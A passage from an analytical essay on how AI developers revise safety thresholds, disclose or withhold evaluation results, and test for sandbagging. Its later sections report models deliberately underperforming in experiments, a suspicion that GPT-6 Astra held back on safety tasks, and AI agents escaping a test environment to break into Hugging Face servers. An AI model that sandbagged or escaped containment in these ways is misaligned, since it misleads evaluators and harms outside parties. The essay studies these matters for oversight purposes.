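A developer can also leave the threshold alone and weaken the safeguard it triggers, or replace a fixed limit with a judgement. A score of 52 against a limit of 50 is clearly a breach, but people can argue about whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Anthropic moved from fixed limits towards judgement in October 2024, when it dropped tests specified in advance, along with a buffer meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale, and instead required a reasoned case that the model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that tests chosen early may miss new dangers or be too strict, and that nobody yet knew how large a buffer should be. These are good reasons, but the revision also removed a requirement that the company had not fully met, since Anthropic (2026) records that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the old buffer.

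The last method is to compare a model with rivals' models. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses after its developer's precautions. A developer making a marginal risk argument takes the danger from other developers' models as given and counts only what its own model adds.

Suppose a group of attackers would use any unguarded model they could get, creating a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, and five developers each release one. The attackers need only one model, so the total risk would stay at 4 percent if any single developer withdrew its model. Each model therefore has an absolute risk of 4 percent and a marginal risk of zero. If the limit is 1 percent, all five developers fail an absolute test and pass a marginal one, though the public faces the same danger whichever way the risk is measured. A developer might think the absolute test pointless, since obeying it alone would lose the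 company business and protect nobody. But the first developer to release such a model can't use this argument unless it counts models that its rivals have yet to release.

### The insider rule before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic calls its successive sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes measures against misuse and a security standard for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

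On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, effective on 14 May, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The new version defined a sophisticated insider as one who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, so an employee could count as sophisticated without any unusual skill. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

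Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and explained it in the policy's change log. It said the main danger at this level was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's safeguards) than through theft. In its view, the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to that risk. For models that can automate AI research, the company was more concerned about sabotage by the AI itself.

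Outsiders can't check how few those employees were, because Anthropic published no number and did not explain what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers any direct work with the weights, the exclusion could apply to much of the technical staff. Critics added that hackers often break in through an employee's account, so weak protection against insiders may also weaken protection against the criminal groups the standard still covers. The standard also has to last until a model reaches the next threshold, when the weights may be far more valuable to a thief.

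The timing drew the sharpest criticism. A company that comfortably met the old standard had little reason to loosen it eight days before the release. Anthropic may have failed to meet it, or met it only with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR design the first policies of this kind and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its own, later gave some support to this suspicion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalled that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it required that even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met. The May revision, which he did not mention, settled the disagreement in favour of the lower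 bar.

A developer can change a requirement late in good faith, because it learns most about a danger as the danger approaches and may discover only then that the requirement is too strict. But publishing requirements early gives outsiders time to object, and eight days is too short for that. Anthropic also followed a rule in the same policy that worked against its commercial interest. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model reached the ASL-3 threshold, because it could not rule this out.

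In September 2023 Anthropic also committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1 of its policy replaced that promise with one to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level. By May 2025 the policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally promised. When Obsolete asked about the dropped commitment that month for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said the company had a defined process for revising it.

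### Dropping the commitment to pause

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

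The change is clearest for models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. In version 3.0, it recommends that developers make these models hard for even well-resourced attackers to steal or jailbreak, but it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses of its own models.

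Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over all competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue would be strongest.

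Anthropic can now use marginal risk as part of its case for releasing a model. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to secure regulation. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision if the argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, but high absolute risk no longer prevents a release by itself.

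Anthropic's main reason is that one developer can't make the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports.

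Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that he and others had set the early thresholds badly because they asked what would make the risk low without asking what a company could achieve. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that could last years. He doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else, because a developer may spend a long period unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. More than nine months after applying ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk from its models' help with weapons, despite a large randomized trial.

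He also says that crossing a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

This is first-hand evidence of the incentive from someone who worked on the assessments, but weaker evidence of what the company did. Karnofsky was arguing for removing the consequences that caused the pressure, so he had a reason to emphasize it, and it would have been hard for him to accuse his colleagues of giving in to it. But Anthropic had also acknowledged the room for judgement two weeks before version 3.0, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.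 The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also notes that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that it had crossed a threshold. If crossing a threshold would cost a company $5 billion, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model falls short of it. Lighter consequences should make Anthropic's assessments more candid, but they also make the threshold less useful as a restraint, and having no consequences would remove most of the protection. Independent assessment would ease this conflict without removing the consequences. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions.

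Whether the old threshold was a mistake depends on its purpose. Karnofsky considers it a design flaw that Anthropic could meet the requirements in time only by pausing. But a rule that requires a company to stop until it has adequate safeguards is supposed to stop it when it cannot put them in place. In his view, a voluntary pause was never a central aim of these policies, which were meant to speed up work on safeguards and help prepare for regulation. He credits the old policy with jailbreak protections that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved.

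Many people had understood Anthropic's policy as binding. One critic replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said so on more than a dozen occasions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the policy always allowed revisions. Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate. Under version 3.0, it can continue development without invoking an exception.

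Without tripwires, risk can also rise gradually. Suppose each new model adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and each report accurately describes a small increase. After eight models the chance has risen by four points, and the company has never had to decide whether that was acceptable. Anthropic's reports must address overall risk, so an attentive reader could follow the increase, but no particular level of risk forces a decision to stop.

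Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it specified that its threshold for doubled research speed referred to overall progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. Later that month, in version 3.2, it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists another version in July.

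### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, already allowed for comparisons with rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

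Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to the clause, among other things. The clause lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then lower its own to 4. The last condition stops OpenAI from going below the rival, so two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But a third developer at 1 would allow both to lower their safeguards again.

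The condition on overall risk tests how much risk a model adds, and it could prevent such a fall if OpenAI applied it strictly. A second dangerous model adds little risk if attackers can already do everything they want with the first, but it adds more if it is more capable or easier to get. OpenAI itself would judge how much risk the model adds. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

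### Correction or convenience

Four signs help to distinguish a threshold revised to fix a mistake from one revised to suit the developer. The most important is whether, at the time of the change, the developer already knew or could guess how its model would compare with the old threshold. Developers test models throughout training, so they rarely change a threshold with no idea of how the model will compare, but a change made when the model is far below the threshold is less suspect than one made just before the model crosses it.

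The direction of revisions also matters. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy, six in a row would all loosen it only once in 64 times. But early thresholds may have been deliberately cautious, in which case even honest corrections would mostly loosen them. Which requirements change is more informative than the direction. Anthropic has also tightened its policy. In March 2025, for instance, it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but that capability was still some way off, whereas the insider rule was about to apply.

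Advance notice gives outsiders time to object before a change affects a release. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, whereas version 3.0 allows publication on the same day. Neither version sets a minimum notice period. The published reasons for a change should be specific enough to check and should apply equally to a model that had scored much lower.

| Sign | ASL-3 insider rule, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | OpenAI's clause, April 2025 |
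|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight days before the first release under ASL-3 | As the next thresholds were approaching | Written before any adjustment under it |
| Direction | Looser | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Looser, with conditions |
| Notice | About a week | None before it took effect, but before an admitted crossing | Clause published in advance, no notice period for using it |
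| Reasons | Brief, with the number of employees missing | Detailed, with admitted mistakes | Brief, with stated conditions |

Of the three changes, the one to the insider rule looks most like it was made for convenience, although it may have been the least important. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how many employees the new wording excluded and whether the company met the old standard on 13 May 2025.

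Version 3.0 is harder to classify. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, and his argument that one company pausing alone achieves little would apply whatever the latest model had scored. He also opposed waiting until the last moment, partly because changing the policy then would have looked worse. But his reasons became urgent because models were nearing the thresholds, and the company has since told investors that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Both their prediction and Karnofsky's account fit what happened, because a badly designed threshold would also become inconvenient as models approached it.

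OpenAI's clause is the strongest on timing because it states in advance when the requirements may change, much as the ISCHEMIA heart trial's protocol did for its primary endpoint. But in the trial an independent panel decided whether to make the change, whereas OpenAI decides for itself.

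## Which AI results developers disclose and which they withhold

A developer that decides whether its own model has reached a danger threshold usually also decides how much of the evidence to publish. Anthropic didn't say how many employees its looser insider rule excluded, so a suspicious reader might conclude that the number was embarrassingly large. Economists have worked out when such suspicion is justified.

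### When silence means bad news

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality gains nothing by staying silent if buyers reason carefully. Suppose a developer tests a model that is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100. The developer can publish the true score or say nothing, but it can't fake one. If readers assume a silent developer scored 50, the average, any developer that scored higher will publish. Only scores below 50 then remain hidden, so readers should assume 25, and developers that scored above 25 will publish too. The reasoning repeats until only a developer that scored 0 has no reason to publish.

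On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring one. Readers should then take silence to mean the highest possible score.

This argument requires readers to know that the developer has a result, and it requires publication to cost nothing. Ronald Dye dropped the first assumption in 1985. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the developer never ran the test, and that it has no way to prove this. Silence could now come from a developer with nothing to publish, whose model would score 50 on average, or from one hiding a poor score. If *q* is the chance that no result exists, developers hide every score below

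cutoff = 100 × √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*)

When *q* is one in four, the cutoff is 33. Developers publish any score above that, and readers who see no score are right to assume 33 on average. Half of the developers who publish nothing have no score to withhold. If *q* is zero, the cutoff falls to zero and every developer publishes, as Grossman and Milgrom concluded.

Robert Verrecchia had dropped the other assumption, that publishing a result does the publisher no harm, in 1983. Suppose everyone knows that the developer has a score, but publishing it would teach rivals something, which hurts the developer as much as losing 20 points. A developer with a score of 40 then does equally well either way. Publishing leaves it with the equivalent of 20, which is also what readers assume if it stays silent, because 20 is the average of all scores from 0 to 40. Developers with scores below 40 don't publish them.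 The more publishing hurts a developer, the less readers can infer from its silence.

An AI developer that withholds test results can plausibly claim to have none, since outsiders seldom know which of the many possible tests it has run. It can also plausibly claim that disclosing how it trains its models would help its rivals, since those details are valuable to them. A developer can also make sure that it has no evidence by not running a test whose result it might not want to publish.

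### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model. By 2025 journalists and developers were treating it as the standard ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few large developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

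Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the model's true score plus some noise, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. Noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but the highest of 27 scores almost always comes from a variant whose score was raised. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 27 equally good variants scores on average 2.0 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation, or typical size of the noise, is 10 points and every variant's true score is 1,200, the developer can expect to publish about 1,220.

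The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.8 standard deviations for the best of three to 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.2 for the best of 50. Singh and colleagues suggested limiting each provider to about three private variants at a time, which would remove more than half of the inflation from testing 27. They also wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, which would leave developers no choice over which scores to disclose.

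LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, test nine unreleased models in early 2025. It also pointed out that a simulation in the paper, which seemed to show a gain of more than 100 points, used a noise level that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

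Their estimate implies noise of about 5 points in each score, though it can be larger when fewer people have voted. In a repeat test that LMArena quotes, the same model scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the noise was 10 to 14 points, and the best of 27 variants would score 20 to 28 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, but it could still reorder closely matched models.

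LMArena's best argument is that the inflation fades as people keep voting after release, because the new votes don't favour the lucky variant. If 2,000 early votes put a model 20 points too high, another 2,000 will cut the error to about 10, provided the old votes still count. For developers that had tested more than ten variants at once, the organisers promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But a developer gets most of its publicity at launch, when the score is most inflated. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use, and if the two differed, later votes would correct the score of the wrong model.

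LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model. This is true if the variants differ in quality. If those differences are as large as the noise, about half of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck. A developer could keep the real improvement and remove the luck from the published score by choosing a variant with one set of votes and scoring it with another.

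### Strong models that stay private

Publishing only the best variant raises a reported result, which helps a developer reach a target. Withholding a strong model lowers outsiders' expectations for the next release, because they judge the trend from the models they know about. Suppose a developer's released models score 150, 157 and 164 at six-month intervals, while a private model already scores 178. Outsiders will expect the next model to score about 171, so the developer can beat their forecast by 7 points by releasing the private model. Until then, a regulator watching for a dangerous acceleration will see steady progress of 7 points every six months.

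A developer can have ordinary reasons to keep a model private. The model may cost too much to run or need safeguards that don't exist yet, and the developer earns nothing from selling it while it stays private. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed one such model. In August 2026 it revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company called it Model 2 and had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credited Anthropic with publishing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Because it disclosed Model 2, Anthropic is unlikely to have been trying to hide its progress.

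Even so, unreleased models affected what outsiders could conclude about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails when the internal models are included, and the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. METR could include the internal models because Anthropic had given it their scores. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline by using the date on which most employees got access to each.

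### The threshold of doubled progress

The pace matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the policy, progress has doubled if a year brings as much of it as "one would see in two years at baseline" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects all of the following: progress doubles, AI rather than more staff or computing power plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

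Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, according to a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up by now at around ten times.

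Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal emoji polls on how much faster AI made them. The match is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But it shows how someone could truthfully tell investors that AI makes researchers twelve times as fast and tell regulators that progress has not quite doubled.

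### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized the company's public position that day, which was that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa quotes the exact words, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

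Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's private estimate next to its public statement. Researchers could make a similar comparison for the Japanese companies that gave confidential forecasts to the government. In this case, the public statement agreed with the company's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was, so a reader could just as well have assumed a speed-up of 1.3 times. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, so the missing figure would have changed what some well-informed people believed.

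Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the wording, because rivals would have learned little more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". A better defence is that the threshold also requires AI to be a cause of the speed-up, so the figure alone didn't decide whether it was met. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had produced the speed-up of 2025, although it thought its models were a key reason why the faster pace had continued. Within weeks, it also published a more informative figure, estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

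METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report, but found the evidence for it inadequate. This time METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's August conclusion was therefore reasonable, but it sounded more certain than the people behind it were.

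### How fast, compared with what

On the same day, METR published a separate study estimating that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, for instance about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

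The estimate is also sensitive to the base period, because the acceleration is a ratio:

acceleration = current rate of progress ÷ rate in the base period

If a developer normally gains 12 points a year, gains only 8 a year during a slow stretch, and now gains 16, its progress is twice as fast as in the slow stretch but only a third faster than normal, because some of the apparent acceleration is a recovery. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so the true figure could be below 1.9. To guard against this, its policy also requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI.

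A developer that could freely choose the base period for measuring acceleration could control the result. A slow period would make the acceleration look larger and impress investors, while a fast one would make it look smaller and keep the developer below its own threshold. Anthropic's base period was slow, so it can't have helped the company stay below its threshold.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make some of the later growth only a correction and 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

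METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

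### Evidence that readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where important evidence was missing.

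This is the kind of cost Verrecchia described. If Anthropic would have removed the same material whether it was favorable or not, readers can't infer much from its absence. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. A developer worried about an AI race has a good reason not to publish them.

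The redactions, however, weakened the public case that Anthropic had reached its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, describes the missing evidence as further support for acceleration. Cotra still concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

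If Anthropic had mainly wanted to hide the acceleration, it would have been foolish to give METR the scores of its unreleased models. A developer that shows evidence to an outsider in confidence largely avoids informing rivals, and the outsider can then publish a conclusion. Readers still have to trust the outsider's judgement, in this case "much more than would be ideal", according to METR.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

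Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was finishing its work. Zinner compared three successive filings in which the company described the threshold differently. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's two reports, it stated that it had met the threshold.

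The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the card covered one model, while Anthropic based its decision in the filing on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

Relying on expectations makes sense for a safety threshold because a benchmark score reflects research that has already happened. If Anthropic waited for scores to show that progress had doubled, the models responsible would already be in use. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it had removed from METR's report.

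The choice of document matters too. Anthropic disclosed the determination in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Lawyers will be wary of putting a sentence as reassuring as "not yet by a factor of 2" in such a prospectus. Investors may also welcome the news, as with Google's progress. Anthropic thus had legal and commercial reasons to acknowledge in November what it had played down in August.

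Anthropic also had new evidence. Its August statement covered the period up to mid-July, whereas METR's estimate of a doubling, published in November, was for October. Because the uncertainty range ran from well below 2 to well above it, a company could honestly have said either "not yet" or "met" on much the same data. The change between the two shows how much depends on a company's wording when its best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. It doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone in August.

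### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

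In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports both OpenAI's and Korbak's accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details.

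Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee can be authorized to talk to an evaluator and still share information that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly when the information is unwelcome. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rule. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting commercial secrets or limiting what METR could learn.

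The dismissals could affect disclosure even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An employee who isn't sure what they may share will tend to leave out anything doubtful, and an evaluator won't know what is missing. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without revealing secrets by telling its staff exactly what they may share with METR.

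## Deliberate underperformance by AI systems, and the search for it

A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately scores below its ability, can mislead even an evaluator who sees every test result. Sandbagging is hard to tell from an unintentional low score, which can come from a lack of ability or from weak elicitation.

### Why a model might do badly

Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 test tasks, and its developer delays the release of any model that solves 50 or more. The model would avoid the delay by solving only 45. On a test with no threshold, it might solve 60 so that evaluators expect about 60 next time, as in the ratchet effect. Or it might stop at 70 because the other 10 tasks it can solve take a lot of work.

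Researchers have observed models underperforming to escape a consequence, but mainly in tests that explicitly described the consequence. Nobody seems to have reported a model underperforming to keep later expectations low. Underperformance to save effort is harder to rule out because it looks much like ordinary failure.

Withheld effort matters most on work that people can't easily check. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates hiding a dangerous ability from holding back on safety work, such as security reviews or alignment research. Such work usually has no answer key. A human or a weaker model checks it, and may not notice if the model being checked reports the obvious flaws in a program but leaves out the hard ones. In September 2026 the newsletter Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that GPT-6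 Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. He suspected the model was holding back because it disliked the work, rather than to avoid effort.

A developer can also make its model underperform. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests for help with building leading language models, such as designing large training systems. Anthropic wrote in the system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and later revised them, according to the card's change log. Anthropic disclosed the limits, so it was hardly trying to deceive evaluators, but an outside tester who missed that passage could have underestimated the model's skill at AI research.

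Nobody seems to have caught a developer making a model underperform to keep it below a danger threshold. A developer could also cause underperformance by mistake. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse requests may teach it to give poor answers instead.

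### The experiments of 2024

In early experiments, researchers told models to do badly. For *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues used a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's questions) to tell the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under other instructions. It could fail on dangerous subjects while keeping its general performance.

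Later that year the testing company Apollo Research replaced the order with an incentive. It gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50 percent of the test's arithmetic questions right. The model scored lower with this warning than without it. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, it wrote that it needed to underperform.

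Both experiments used models that developers have long since replaced. The experiments showed that a language model could selectively lower its score, and that a stated consequence could be enough to make it do so.

### Hitting a requested score

To stay just under a ceiling, a model also needs some control over how badly it does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, measured this with 200 multiple-choice questions. Researchers first recorded each model's honest score, then asked it to achieve one of eight target scores between 0 and 100 percent. For the targets below the honest score, they calculated

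average miss = average of |score obtained − score requested|

A model that honestly scores 80 and ignores a request for 20 misses by 60 points. A model with perfect control misses by zero.

| Model | Honest score | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 91% | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 86% | 37 |
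| QwQ-32B | 90% | 56 |

DeepSeek-V3 came fairly close to the requested scores, while QwQ-32B's scores seem to have depended little on the request. Even DeepSeek-V3 missed by 11 points on average, so a request for 45 could easily produce a score above a ceiling of 50.

The researchers concluded that models which follow instructions well are easier to push into underperforming. Their figures support this unevenly: Qwen3-8B did well on their instruction-following test but still missed its target by an average of 48 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in an update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the conclusion and wrote that several closed models show "pronounced sandbagging behavior". But the models were doing what the researchers asked, so the experiment measured how well a model can control its score and provides little evidence about whether it would lower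 the score on its own initiative.

### The lesson of the chimpanzees

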